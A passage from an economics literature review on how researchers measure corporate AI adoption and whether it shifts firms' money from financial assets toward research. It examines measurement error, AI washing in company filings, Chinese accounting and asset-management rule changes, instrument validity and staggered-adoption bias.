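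These are clearly strategic holdings, but their purpose makes them a poor guide to other companies. A chip maker or cloud company that invests in a developer helps fund its own future sales. A supermarket chain that uses AI to forecast demand doesn't have this incentive, because it sells nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic. It can subscribe to the technology, and owning a small part of the developer would not improve its forecasts.

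These companies' stakes in AI developers have more to do with their position as suppliers in a market that grew very quickly after 2022 than with their own adoption of AI, which came earlier. Yu and colleagues score Alphabet and Nvidia at 5 in every year from 2016 to 2025. Amazon reached 5 in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

A careless researcher could mistake these stakes in AI developers for evidence about AI adoption. In a comparison of equity stakes between high-scoring and low-scoring companies in the S&P 500, the high-scoring group would contain Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia. Their holdings are so large that the group's average in dollars would be high even if its other members held no stakes at all. Firm fixed effects would solve part of the problem, because changes in a company's holdings don't directly affect the estimated link with AI if its score never changes. But Amazon's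 and Microsoft's scores changed during the period, so it would be safer to leave out all companies that sell chips, cloud services or models to AI developers.

### The missing study of ordinary adopters

No published study appears to estimate how a US company's own use of AI affects its later cash, equity stakes or corporate venture investment (an established company's investment in start-ups). The nearest evidence is from Babina and colleagues, who found a link between cash in 2010 and later AI hiring, rather than between AI use and later cash. The two 2026 studies have suitable data on AI use but do not report these outcomes.

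Both studies take their financial data from Compustat, a standard database of company accounts that includes cash and several kinds of investment, so the gap is not mainly due to a lack of data. A first test for cash would need little more than using it as the outcome in the regressions that Yu and colleagues already run. Testing strategic stakes would take more work because the accounts do not identify them.

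Corporate venture investment might be a better place to start, since records of funding rounds often name the investors and the date. A relevant case would be a drug company that starts using machine learning and then buys a stake in a start-up that designs molecules. The stake could give the company early access to a method it cannot yet rent. This reason does not apply to a general chatbot, which companies can already rent. To learn whether such cases are common, a researcher would have to count companies' new investments before and after they adopted AI, and compare them with those of similar companies that adopted it later or not at all.

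## What the measures of AI use and financial holdings capture

To test how AI adoption changes a company's investments, researchers first have to identify the companies that use AI. They have relied on five signs of adoption: AI employees, job postings, installed software, words in annual reports, and AI assets in company accounts. With any of these signs, they can count a firm that hardly uses AI as an adopter and miss one that depends on it. In the table, Everest and Caterpillar are real cases from the annual reports that Yu and colleagues scored, and the other firms are hypothetical.

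| Sign of adoption | A firm it wrongly counts | A firm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI employees | A bank whose "machine learning specialists" mostly prepare ordinary sales reports | An insurer that subscribes to a chatbot and has no AI specialists |
| Job postings | A retailer that advertises for AI engineers but cannot hire any | A drug company that gets its AI team by buying a start-up |
| Installed software | A chemical company where one analyst installed TensorFlow and never used it | A hospital chain whose ordinary scheduling software has AI built in |
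| Annual-report words | Everest, which mentions only the cost of future AI regulation | Caterpillar, whose reports describe no current use of AI despite its "smart" machinery |
| AI assets in the accounts | A hotel group that buys office computers and a booking system | A manufacturer that rents all its AI from a cloud company |

Some of the disagreement between measures arises because they record different things. Babina points out that datasets on AI differ in whether they capture inventing AI or using it, and building it in-house or buying it. A bank that buys all its AI counts as an adopter in data on software but not in data on staff, and both records are accurate.

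### How far the measures agree

Babina and colleagues use a rank correlation to compare the share of AI jobs in résumés with the share in job postings. The correlation is 1 if firms rank in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Rank correlation | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Adjusted for industry, location and firm characteristics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

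The raw correlation rises and the adjusted one falls, so it is unclear whether the measures have become more alike. By 2018 both correlations are about 0.5. At that level, roughly half the firms in the top quarter by one measure are also in the top quarter by the other, compared with a quarter by chance.

A simple model shows what this could do to the results. Suppose each measure equals a firm's true AI adoption plus a random error, and the errors in the two measures are equally large and unrelated. The correlation between the measures is then

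$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true adoption}}{\text{variance of true adoption} + \text{variance of the error}}$$

and a simple regression on either measure finds only $\lambda$ times the true effect. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a true effect of 20% would appear as 10%. Firm fixed effects often make this worse, because they remove the lasting differences between firms and leave the yearly errors in place. Random error of this kind hides real effects but does not invent them.

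Ren, Feng and Xiao, in *AI’s Double-Edged Sword*, measure AI use at Chinese listed firms in four ways. They count AI words in annual reports, have a language model rate the AI investment that managers describe, calculate the AI share of recruitment on a large job site, and add up AI-related assets from the notes to the accounts.

| Pair of measures | Correlation across all observations | Average correlation within a firm over time |
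|---|---|---|
| Words and language-model rating | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Words and job postings | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Language-model rating and job postings | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Assets and words | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Assets and language-model rating | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Assets and job postings | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The two highest correlations are the least surprising, because the keyword measure and the language-model rating come from the same reports, and Ren and colleagues draw the keywords for reports and for job postings from the same two sources. The correlations within firms are also weaker evidence than they look, because two measures that both rise over the years at most firms will be correlated even if neither shows when a particular firm adopted AI. Most regressions remove this common trend with year effects, and the remaining correlation could be much weaker.

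The asset measure is the broadest of the four. It includes intangible assets described as "software", "systems" or "data", and equipment such as computers and servers, so much of the total is probably ordinary information technology. Ren and colleagues enter zero for the roughly 10% of observations with no data. They then divide the total by sales, so a firm's ratio doubles if its sales halve and its AI assets stay the same. At the highest value in their data, AI assets are worth about 3.5 times a year's sales.

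The choice of measure affects their conclusions. In one test, they ask whether firms with more AI than their industry's average are closer to default, meaning their assets exceed their debts by a thinner margin. The link is clear with the asset measure (a t-statistic of −4.4) and with job postings (−2.3), weak with words (−1.7), and undetectable with the language-model rating (−1.1). The asset measure, which gives the strongest result, also rises when sales collapse, and a collapse in sales would itself bring a firm closer to default.

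### What firms say about AI and what they have

Many AI keywords in company documents do not describe the company's own use of AI. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) compares keyword matches at US public firms with human judgements and finds that only 49% are substantiated claims about the firm itself. Most of the false matches in the early years were unrelated acronyms and other coincidental matches, while most of the later ones were passages about AI outside the firm.

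Longer word lists may add more false matches than genuine ones. Yu and colleagues found that most relevant paragraphs contain "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "AI" or "ML".

The gap between companies' mentions of AI and their use of it has widened since ChatGPT's release. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines about 33,000 filings by S&P 500 companies and checks a language model's classifications against 1,000 passages reviewed by hand.

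| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29 | 185 |
| Passages describing AI in current use, per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share describing current use | 25.8% | 13.5% |

In 2023, passages mentioning AI rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while passages about current use stayed at about nine. A word count would therefore show a sharp rise in adoption that year, although companies reported no more use than before. Karasan's checks also suggest caution about using language models to fix this problem, because the model alone missed almost half of the passages that described current use.

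Much of the new text on AI in company reports is about risk. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, find that the share of UK annual reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The share mentioning AI adoption rose from 13.8% to 45.2% over the same period.

Some firms also exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". Year effects do not correct for this, because firms exaggerate to different degrees. In March 2024 the US securities regulator took action against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI.

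*Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) ranks US firms against their peers by how much they disclose about their AI investment and, separately, by their share of AI-skilled staff. It finds no significant relation between the two rankings. Some firms disclose less than they could, perhaps to keep rivals from learning their plans. Similarly, *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) finds that how much firms talked about AI in calls with investors from 2016 to 2024 does not predict their later AI hiring or AI patents, although their AI staffing does predict later AI patents.

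Both comparisons use a firm's staff as the benchmark, which is too strict for firms that buy their AI. For example, an insurer that truthfully describes a chatbot it rents would appear to exaggerate its AI use. The patent results are better evidence against text measures, but patents measure the invention of AI more than its use.

Ju finds that firms whose rivals have invested heavily in research hire more AI staff, but their AI disclosure rises by more than their hiring. This exaggeration is Ju's most troubling result for research on innovation, because such a firm might respond to its rivals both by raising its own research budget and by writing more about AI. A regression on AI words would then attribute to AI an increase in research spending that competition caused. Unlike random error, this bias can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none.

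Reading each mention in context should help. In *Analyzing the market’s reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues sorted the AI mentions in US annual reports from 2005 to 2018 by hand and found that about 60% described a concrete plan. The table gives the later change in research spending, in percentage points of total assets.

| First kind of AI mention | Change | Change, allowing for the previous year's research |
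|---|---|---|
| Concrete plan | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Vague | +1.9 (not significant) | +1.6 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Irrelevant | +0.3 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |

Basnet and colleagues conclude that only concrete plans lead to more research. Irrelevant mentions seem to mean little, but the estimates for vague and concrete mentions are too close to show that the two differ, especially in the last column.

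### When words and patents point in opposite directions

Rech and colleagues use AI words and AI patents to predict which Chinese firms will receive the "special treatment" label, which mostly goes to companies with two consecutive years of losses. Adding the AI data helped most of their models find one to three more of the 51 distressed firms in 2023.

Whether AI use predicts higher or lower risk for a firm depends on how it is measured. More AI words in the whole annual report generally lower the predicted risk, but more in the section where managers discuss the business raise it, at least in models trained on recent years. AI patents also generally lower the predicted risk. Among the firms already in most danger, however, patents raise it and AI words in either place lower it.

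Rech and colleagues suggest that a troubled firm that says a lot about AI may be re-equipping itself to recover. But its managers also have a strong reason to promise a turnaround, and a prediction model cannot show which explanation is right. Measures of AI use based on company statements and on patents disagree about these firms. Because troubled firms often sell securities and cut research, the choice of measure could change the estimated link between AI and both financial holdings and research spending.

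### What research spending and patents leave out

Reported research spending includes only what a company labels as research. If a supermarket chain's staff build a model to forecast demand, their pay may appear among ordinary running costs. Many studies enter zero when a firm reports no research, even though the firm may still be innovating. If the chain later labels this pay as research to show investors how much it spends on AI, its reported research can jump from zero even though the same people are doing the same work.

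Chinese companies usually included research expenses in administrative costs on their income statements until 2018, when the Ministry of Finance gave research its own line. In studies that use income statement figures, an apparent rise in research spending after that change may reflect better reporting.

Patents are easier to count but appear late. Rech and colleagues note that an application usually becomes public after 18 months, so a wave of Chinese filings in 2018 would show up in 2019 and 2020. Counting patents by application year avoids this delay, but the last years of data will still be incomplete.

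Counting patents by the year they were granted can reverse the apparent order of events. Basnet and colleagues find that firms receive more patents in the year after they first mention AI. But US patents typically take about two years from application to grant, so the firms had probably applied for most of these before the mention. The firms may already have been inventing more before they described their work, which Basnet and colleagues also consider possible.

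### How China's new rules moved financial assets

The balance-sheet line for long-term equity investments is narrower than the "long-term financial assets" in the Chinese studies, which can also include property, but it too is an incomplete measure of strategic holdings. In a group's consolidated accounts, it covers joint ventures and companies over which the group has significant influence, usually through a stake of at least 20%. It would include a 25% stake in a property developer but not a 5% stake in an AI start-up.

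The accounting category for that 5% stake changed during the period these studies cover, because China's Ministry of Finance aligned its rules for financial instruments with the international standard, IFRS 9. Companies listed both in mainland China and elsewhere, such as Hong Kong, had to apply the new rules from January 2018, and other listed companies from January 2019. The new rules abolished two categories, available-for-sale assets and held-to-maturity investments.

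| Asset | Usual line before | Usual line after |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought to resell | Trading assets | Trading assets |
| Small stake in a start-up, kept for years | Available-for-sale assets | Other non-current financial assets, or other equity instruments |
| Bond kept until repayment | Held-to-maturity investments | Debt investments |
| Bond that the firm may keep or sell | Available-for-sale assets | Other debt investments |
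| Stake with significant influence | Long-term equity investments | Unchanged |
| Building let to tenants | Investment property | Unchanged |

Under the new rules, the category depends on why the firm holds the asset and what payments the asset promises. Shares promise no fixed payments, so a firm normally records them at market value and includes gains and losses in profit. If it does not hold the shares for trading, it can decide, when it first records them, to keep those gains and losses out of profit permanently. It then reports the shares as "other equity instruments".

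Suppose a manufacturer has total assets of 1,000 million yuan, including 40 million in small start-up stakes, 20 million in a joint venture and 10 million in an office block that it rents out. Its long-term financial share is 7%. In January 2019, the start-up stakes are no longer classified as available-for-sale. A researcher who keeps using the old list of categories will find a long-term share of 3%, although the firm has sold nothing. If the researcher counts all assets measured at fair value through profit or loss as short-term, the other 4% may appear in the short-term share.

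Guo and colleagues' measure of long-term assets includes the two abolished categories but none of the new ones. Year effects remove the average drop this causes, but the measured assets of firms with many small stakes would fall more than those of other firms. The estimated rise in digital firms' long-term assets would therefore be too small if they held more of these stakes than other firms, and too large if they held fewer. Companies that switched to the new categories in 2018 distort the estimate further, because their figures change a year before everyone else's.

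The new rules also took effect around the time the government approved the first AI pilot zones, in May 2019. If manufacturers in Shanghai and Shenzhen held more available-for-sale assets than manufacturers elsewhere, a measure based on the old categories would show their financial assets falling just as the zones began. The rules could also affect Li, Zhao and Xie's finding that firms writing more about data held fewer trading assets. Many investments were reclassified as trading assets, so firms with few investments to reclassify would seem to fall behind other firms in trading assets.

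The new rules changed the recorded values of financial holdings as well as their categories. Under the old rules, firms usually recorded shares in unlisted companies at cost. The new rules generally require an estimate of their current value, so a start-up stake bought for 10 million yuan could appear in the 2019 accounts at 30 million.

A careful study would use the notes to the accounts to combine the old and new lines into groups that mean the same thing in every year, and would check whether its result depends on the year of the switch. The new line for "other equity instruments" might help to identify strategic holdings, since a firm can use it only for shares it does not hold for trading. However, using the line is voluntary, and some firms may do so simply to keep swings in share prices out of their profits.

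## Whether the studies show cause and effect

There is good evidence that companies that already have money and a record of invention tend to adopt AI first, so a link between AI and research spending may arise because wealth and research lead to AI adoption. Babina and colleagues find that AI adoption is linked to firm size as well as to earlier cash. A firm with about eight times the sales of another in 2010 went on to raise its share of AI workers by 0.23 standard deviations more. Chatterji and colleagues find that ChatGPT Enterprise customers had invested more before the product existed. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* summarises that study by saying that adopters had "stronger financial measures", including higher research investment, which readers could easily mistake for a result of using ChatGPT.

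Acharya and colleagues argue that reverse causation is less of a concern in their data because AI adopters spent less on research, relative to their assets, than other firms did. But drug companies, which have large research budgets, are common among the non-adopters. The comparison is also little evidence about timing, since a firm with a modest research budget may adopt AI just as it decides to raise that budget.

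Researchers often respond by relating this year's outcome to AI use in an earlier year. Yu and colleagues do this, but warn that firms may adopt AI because they expect higher demand. Suppose a carmaker wins a contract in 2023 to supply a large customer from 2025. It hires AI engineers in 2024 and doubles its research budget in 2025. The contract caused both changes, even though the hiring came before the budget increase.

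Tests for earlier growth have the same weakness, because a contract that begins in 2025 does not affect sales in 2022. Babina and colleagues partly address this by controlling for Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets, which rises when investors expect growth. Their results hold, but managers may know about a contract before investors do.

A firm's financial assets may fall after it adopts AI because it saved for the project beforehand. If a firm that normally holds 10% of its assets in cash raises that to 14% to pay for an AI project and then spends the extra, its cash ratio falls by four percentage points after adoption. A study could report that AI moved money out of financial assets, when the firm has only returned to its usual level.

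### The asset-management rules of 2018

In April 2018 China's financial regulators issued new rules for asset management products, investments that banks, trust companies and other institutions run for clients. Many of these products carried an unwritten guarantee that the institution would cover any losses, which made them attractive to companies with spare money. The rules banned such guarantees. A draft of the rules, as explained by the People's Bank of China, also barred heavily indebted companies from investing in the products. Institutions had until the end of 2020 to comply, according to China Daily's *Rules set to tighten asset management* (2018). These rules were separate from the reform that introduced new accounting categories for financial assets.

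*Strong financial regulation and the intelligent transformation of enterprises* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) treats the regulation as a natural experiment and finds that it increased firms' use of AI. In the paper's model, the regulation limits companies' financial investments and eases their access to finance, which leaves more money for AI. The effect appears mainly at state-owned and high-technology firms and in the more developed eastern regions.

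The rules also seem to have increased research. *De‐financialization and the Increase in Corporate Research and Development Intensity* (Wang and Dong, 2025) finds that research intensity rose most at firms that had held more financial assets beforehand. *Strong financial regulation, shadow banking, and enterprise innovation inputs* (Zhang, 2025) finds a similar increase at firms that had been heavily involved in shadow banking, which is lending outside the regulated banking system.

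In a hypothetical example, a policy restricts some financial products, of which firm A held many and firm B held none. That policy alone could produce all the signs of a shift from financial assets to innovation, even if AI had no effect on either.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial assets / total assets | 12% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Research spending / total assets | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
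| AI words in the annual report | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

A regression with firm and year effects would show that each extra AI word is associated with one percentage point less in financial assets and a quarter of a point more in research. Year effects alone would not correct for the rules, so the researcher would have to let the effect of the rules vary with each firm's financial assets in 2017. *Disruption of corporate financialization and labor cost growth* (Liu, 2023) measures exposure to the rules this way and finds that labour costs rose faster at the more exposed firms. Part of that increase could come from the pay of AI specialists.

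The rules may have distorted the estimates, since the link Li, Zhao and Xie found between data use and lower financial assets shrank by about a third when they controlled for the rules. Feng's results on the pilot zones are also open to doubt, because the first zones opened only a year after the rules. If manufacturers in Shanghai and Shenzhen had held more of the restricted products than manufacturers elsewhere, the rules could explain why their financial assets fell and their research rose.

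The rules are less likely to explain the rise in financial assets that Guo and colleagues report, because the rules should have lowered the estimate. This would not hold for firms that moved money from the restricted products into bank deposits, which the study counts as short-term financial assets.

It is less clear that the rules made it easier for firms to raise money. *Financial market regulation and corporate social responsibility* cites research by Jiang and colleagues, which found that the rules reduced shadow banking but raised financing costs for ordinary companies. Firms may still have moved money from the restricted products into AI, but they would have done so despite tighter credit.

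### Managers, subsidies and demand

Other changes can also raise both AI use and research. Acharya and colleagues mention better management and a new strategy that puts more weight on innovation.

The size of the resulting error depends on how strongly the third factor affects research and how much more common it is among adopters. Suppose an able new chief executive raises research spending by 10%. If 60% of adopters have recently appointed one, compared with 20% of other firms, the adopters' research will grow faster by

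$$0.10 \times (0.60 - 0.20) = 0.04,$$

or 4%, even if AI has no effect at all.

To account for demand booms, Babina and colleagues compare firms within narrower industries. This controls for a boom that benefits every maker of medical devices, for example, but not for a large order that only one of them wins. The estimate hardly changes, though it becomes less precise.

Subsidies make cause and effect especially hard to establish in China, where a province may support AI and research at the same time. The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of other digital investment there, because several studies combine both in one index.

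*Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) tries to avoid some of these problems by studying AI in combination with the lean startup method, which means testing early versions of a product on customers and revising it. Suppose firms with neither AI nor the method launch 10 products, those with only AI launch 12, those with only the method launch 11, and those with both launch 16. If the two effects simply added up, firms with both would launch 13, so the combination accounts for three more. A third factor that adds the same number of products at all firms with AI cannot explain those three. But able managers may be especially likely to adopt both, and then their ability would look like a benefit of the combination. The approach also measures only the extra gain from combining the two, so it could not show how AI alone changes a firm's budget.

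### What an instrument has to do

An instrument must meet two conditions. Researchers can check the first, that it predicts AI adoption, in the data. They can only argue for the second, that it affects the outcome in no other way, and test it indirectly. If the second condition fails, the estimate in a simple case becomes

$$\hat{\beta} = \beta + \frac{\gamma}{\pi}$$

where $\beta$ is the true effect of AI, $\pi$ is the effect of the instrument on AI adoption, and $\gamma$ is its effect on the outcome by any other route. A weak instrument has a small $\pi$, which magnifies even a slight failure of the second condition.

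The university instrument meets the first condition. The figures from Babina and colleagues show how far it would have to violate the second to matter. With all controls, $\pi$ is 0.464 and the estimate for sales is 0.317, so a direct effect of 0.147 (0.464 × 0.317) would account for the whole estimate. That would require firms with one standard deviation stronger ties to these universities to grow about 15% more over eight years for reasons unrelated to AI. A direct effect of about 0.06 would explain why the estimate is larger than the ordinary estimate.

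A firm's location could be one source of bias. On average, firms hire 38% of their new graduates from universities in their headquarters state, so the instrument partly reflects where a firm is. Controlling for state effects reduces the estimate for sales from 0.467 to 0.317. A smaller bias may remain, since firms near a strong university may also differ from others in the same state.

The instrument is less convincing for patents than for sales, because a firm that learns from a university laboratory may also invent more without installing any AI software. Acharya and colleagues, who also use the instrument, write that firms with these ties benefit from "AI-related knowledge spillovers", which they treat as a reason such firms adopt AI. They control for ties to the ten highest-ranked universities but, unlike Babina and colleagues, not for ties to universities strong in computer science generally.

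It would be weaker still for equity stakes. Staff and graduates of these universities launch start-ups, and a firm that recruits there may hear about them early and invest. The ties could then increase strategic holdings even if the firm never used AI.

Other instruments, several of them common in research on China, have similar problems.

| Instrument | Why it may predict AI use | Another route to research or financial assets |
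|---|---|---|
| Average AI use at other firms in the industry or city | Firms share suppliers, staff and ideas | Competition or a local boom may change a firm's budget directly |
| Number of AI policies in the province | Policies make AI cheaper | The same policies may pay for research |
| Density of optical cables in the province | Digital technology becomes cheaper | Firms can reach online financial services more easily |
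| Leniency of patent examiners | Firms obtain more AI patents | A patent protects profits and may attract investors |

Averages for other firms are the least convincing. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) states the assumption they require, that other firms' hiring does not directly affect a firm's output. This is hard to defend in a paper about how AI spreads between firms. It is even harder to defend for research spending, because companies watch their rivals and may raise their own budgets in response.

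An industry-wide boom is another problem because it raises both the industry average and the firm's own research. The usual remedy is to add a separate effect for each industry in each year. But the industry average is almost the same for every firm in that industry and year, so this would also remove nearly all of the instrument's variation.

*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) uses the number of AI policies in force in a firm's province at the end of the previous year as its instrument. It sensibly checks firms with no AI staff or AI assets. If the policies affect productivity only through AI, they should have no link with productivity at these firms, and the study finds none. But when the outcome is research spending, an instrument could pass this check and still be invalid. Suppose a province gives a research grant to every firm that starts an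 AI project. Firms without AI receive nothing, so the check would find no effect on them, even though the grant directly raises research spending at the firms that receive it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) uses differences in how lenient patent examiners are, measured on patents unrelated to AI. This comes closer to random assignment, because a firm has little control over which examiner it gets. But the instrument applies only to firms that file AI patents, and an approval changes a firm's legal rights as well as its AI capability. That may matter little for hiring, the study's own subject, but a patent that makes a product more profitable could increase a firm's research budget and its cash.

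### When early adopters become the comparison group

The problem with staggered comparisons can arise even if firms adopt AI at random times. In this hypothetical example, three firms would each spend 10 million a year on research without AI. AI adds 1 million in the year of adoption, 3 million in the next year and 6 million in the year after that.

| Research spending, in millions | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
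|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in 2018 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Firm B, adopts in 2020 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Firm C, never adopts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

From 2019 to 2020, B's spending rises by 1 million and C's does not change, so comparing them gives the correct effect, 1 million. But A's spending rises by 3 million in the same year because its earlier adoption is still taking effect. If A is used as the control for B, the estimate is 1 − 3 = −2 million, and AI seems to reduce research spending.

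An ordinary regression with firm and year effects mixes the good and bad comparisons. For these twelve numbers, it estimates an effect of 1.1 million. The true average over the four firm-years of AI use is (1 + 3 + 6 + 1) / 4 = 2.75 million, so the estimate is less than half the true effect.

The stacked design that Acharya and colleagues use removes the bad comparison. In the group of firms that adopt in 2020, B has only C as a control. In the 2018 group, A can be compared with C throughout and with B until 2019. But the design doesn't solve the problem that firms choose to adopt AI. If B adopted AI because it was about to expand anyway, C is still a poor guide to what B would have done without AI. Future adopters can also be imperfect controls if they start spending more on research while preparing to install AI.

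Guo and colleagues use ordinary firm and year effects, so early digital firms can serve as controls for later ones. Their low-scoring firms are never treated, which limits the resulting bias. If the effect on financial assets grows over time, this bias would make their estimates too small, so it is unlikely to explain the rise they find. The pilot-zone estimates could have the same problem if manufacturers in zones approved in 2019 serve as controls for manufacturers in zones approved in 2021.

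### Why a firm's own words are not an experiment

In the study by Guo and colleagues, a firm's treatment status depends on what it writes in its annual reports, whereas in an experiment it would be assigned at random. Managers also write each report after the year has ended, when they already know what the firm bought and how well it did, so the firm's purchases can affect its digital score.

Matching does not solve this, because firms alike in size, debt and profitability can still have different plans. Guo and colleagues also find no significant difference in financial assets between the groups before digital transformation. This is useful evidence against an existing trend, but it does not rule out a single decision that changed both the firm's technology and its investments.

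The timing makes it more plausible that firms planned the digital strategy and the new investments together. Both kinds of financial assets rise significantly in the first year after the transformation. If digital technology worked by helping firms find and judge long-term investments, the rise would probably come later, because firms would first have to install systems, gather data and look for suitable companies.

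City-wide policies such as the pilot zones avoid this problem, but the government does not choose cities at random either. It has reason to favour places where AI companies are already doing well.

### A direct test of a shift

A convincing test would start with a change in the cost of AI that firms did not choose. For example, a government could offer vouchers that cover half the cost of AI software, computing and specialist staff for three years. If a thousand firms applied and there was money for only 500, a lottery could decide which firms received vouchers. Winners and losers should then be alike on average in management, expected demand and earlier wealth. Companies that sell AI or cloud services should not take part, because cheaper AI would change their sales as well as their costs.

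The researcher would compare all winners with all losers, whether or not they used AI, because firms choose whether to use it and comparing only the users would undo the random assignment. The lottery could also serve as an instrument for AI adoption. It would meet the first condition if winners adopted more AI. The second is harder to meet, because a firm that would have bought AI anyway can use the voucher and put the money it saves into securities. Giving the losers an unrestricted cash grant of similar value would help separate the effect of cheaper AI from the effect of having more money.

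The outcomes should all be parts of one total. The researcher would first turn yearly research spending into a stock, as Chatterji and colleagues do. The share of each use $j$ at firm $i$ is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{ik}}$$

where the amounts $A$ are the research stock, equipment and buildings, cash, traded securities, bonds and equity stakes. Recording financial assets at their purchase price would keep market gains out of the result. Because the shares add up to 100%, the effects on them must add up to zero. For example, the vouchers might change the shares by these amounts:

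| Use of money | Effect on share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Research stock | +1.2 |
| Equipment and buildings | −0.4 |
| Cash and traded securities | −1.0 |
| Bonds | 0.0 |
| Equity stakes | +0.2 |

This would be a shift toward innovation, mostly away from short-term financial assets, with a small rise in strategic holdings. The researcher would need to report the amounts as well as the shares.

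Such a test would need many firms. In the data of Guo and colleagues, the long-term financial share has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 500 firms in each group and similar variation, the margin of error for the difference would be about one point. That is enough to detect a rise of 1.9 points, their main estimate for long-term assets, but not the 0.33 points in their first regression. Reducing the margin to 0.33 points would take about nine times as many firms. The test would need fewer firms if it compared each firm's change since before the lottery, because much of the variation comes from lasting differences between firms.

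## How far the results hold across firms, industries and countries

The average result for US firms combines very different results for small and large ones. Babina and colleagues divide the listed firms in each industry into thirds by number of employees in 2010. The table shows how much more firms in each third grew from 2010 to 2018 for each additional standard deviation of AI investment. The estimates include all controls, and standard errors are in brackets.

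| Third of firms | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.1% (2.1) | −2.1% (3.1) | 0.8% (5.1) |
| Middle | 18.3% (5.0) | 15.7% (5.5) | 17.0% (5.0) |
| Largest | 20.4% (7.6) | 18.2% (9.1) | 24.2% (9.9) |

The estimates rise with firm size, but the only clear gap is between the smallest third of firms and the rest. For the smallest firms, the 95% confidence interval for sales runs from about −4% to 4%. Leaving out the largest 1% or 5% of firms hardly changes the overall estimate.

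Babina and colleagues attribute the gap to data. AI needs data to learn, and large firms collect more of it in the course of business. A biotech company with a large private collection of molecular samples, for example, can use AI on material that its smaller rivals don't have.

Measurement error may also help explain the estimate for small firms. At a firm with 100 US employees, one AI specialist raises the AI worker share by one percentage point, enough to put it among the top tenth of AI investors. At a firm with 10,000 employees, the same hire adds 0.01 percentage points. One misread résumé can therefore make a small firm look like a leading adopter, and such errors push the estimate for small firms toward zero.

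Acharya and colleagues find that after firms install AI software, patents increase about as much at small firms as at big ones. Firms that can raise money easily gain no more than others, and technology firms mostly don't either. The effect on citations is slightly stronger at big firms, but the evidence for this is weak.

This may be partly because patents and sales are different outcomes. A small firm can use AI to invent something and still lack the factory, sales staff or money to sell it widely. Acharya and colleagues also study only firms with at least one patent, so even the small firms in their sample have some ability to invent.

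They also define size differently. A firm counts as big if its assets were at least the industry average in 2015. A few very large firms can raise that average so much that most firms fall below it. Suppose AI adds nothing at the smallest third of firms and 20% at all the others, and 80% of firms are below the average. The average effect in the "small" group is then about 12%, because more than half of its firms benefit. The gap between small and big firms shrinks from 20 points to 8, which a regression could easily miss.

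A firm's focus seems to matter more than its size in these data. The effects of AI are generally stronger at firms with a narrow range of business, although Acharya and colleagues expected AI to help diversified companies most because those companies have more information to process. Focused firms may benefit more because their data are more consistent. A company that makes only pumps has years of comparable records, while a conglomerate may keep its records in several incompatible systems.

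These comparisons are about patents. They do not show whether small adopters raised their research spending as much as large ones did.

### Industries

Babina and colleagues find a positive link between AI investment and growth in manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, finance, and the remaining industries as a group. They exclude technology firms from their main results but find a positive link there too. This is good evidence that the growth result is not limited to one industry.

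The evidence on innovation covers fewer industries. Retailers and banks seldom patent and may report no research spending even when they develop new services, so the usual measures capture little of their innovation.

Many studies also leave out whole industries:

| Study | Technology firms | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Separate results | Included |
| Acharya and colleagues | Included | Excluded |
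| Yu and colleagues | Separate results | Included |
| Liu and Li | Software firms excluded | Excluded |
| Rech and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded |
| Guo and colleagues | Included | No exclusion stated |
| Feng | Manufacturers only | Manufacturers only |

Rech and colleagues drop software and technical services because firms there routinely mention AI and cloud computing, so the mentions don't show when a firm adopted either technology. Acharya and colleagues drop financial firms because their business models and balance sheets differ so much from other companies'. Securities and loans are a bank's main business, so a bank that holds more of them is not moving away from that business. Findings about manufacturers' financial assets therefore do not apply to banks.

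### State-owned and private firms in China

Guo and colleagues split the Chinese firms in their sample by region, ownership and size. The estimates below show the change after digital transformation, in percentage points of total assets, with standard errors in brackets. "Large" means the top 30% by assets.

| Firms | Short-term financial assets | Long-term financial assets |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern region | 0.96 (0.22) | 3.25 (0.14) |
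| Other regions | 1.41 (0.32) | 2.57 (0.22) |
| State-owned | 2.21 (0.28) | 3.00 (0.24) |
| Not state-owned | 0.51 (0.23) | 3.21 (0.12) |
| Large | 2.04 (0.30) | 2.71 (0.27) |
| Small and medium | 1.14 (0.22) | 3.06 (0.12) |

Guo and colleagues report that all six differences between groups are statistically significant, but the standard errors support only three. In those three, state-owned firms added more short-term assets than other firms, large firms added more than smaller ones, and eastern firms added more long-term assets than firms elsewhere. The difference in long-term assets between state-owned and other firms, for example, is only 0.21 points, with a standard error of about 0.27. The paper relies on Chow tests, which normally check whether any of the coefficients differ between two groups, including those on debt or firm age, so a result can be significant even if digital technology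 has the same effect in both groups.

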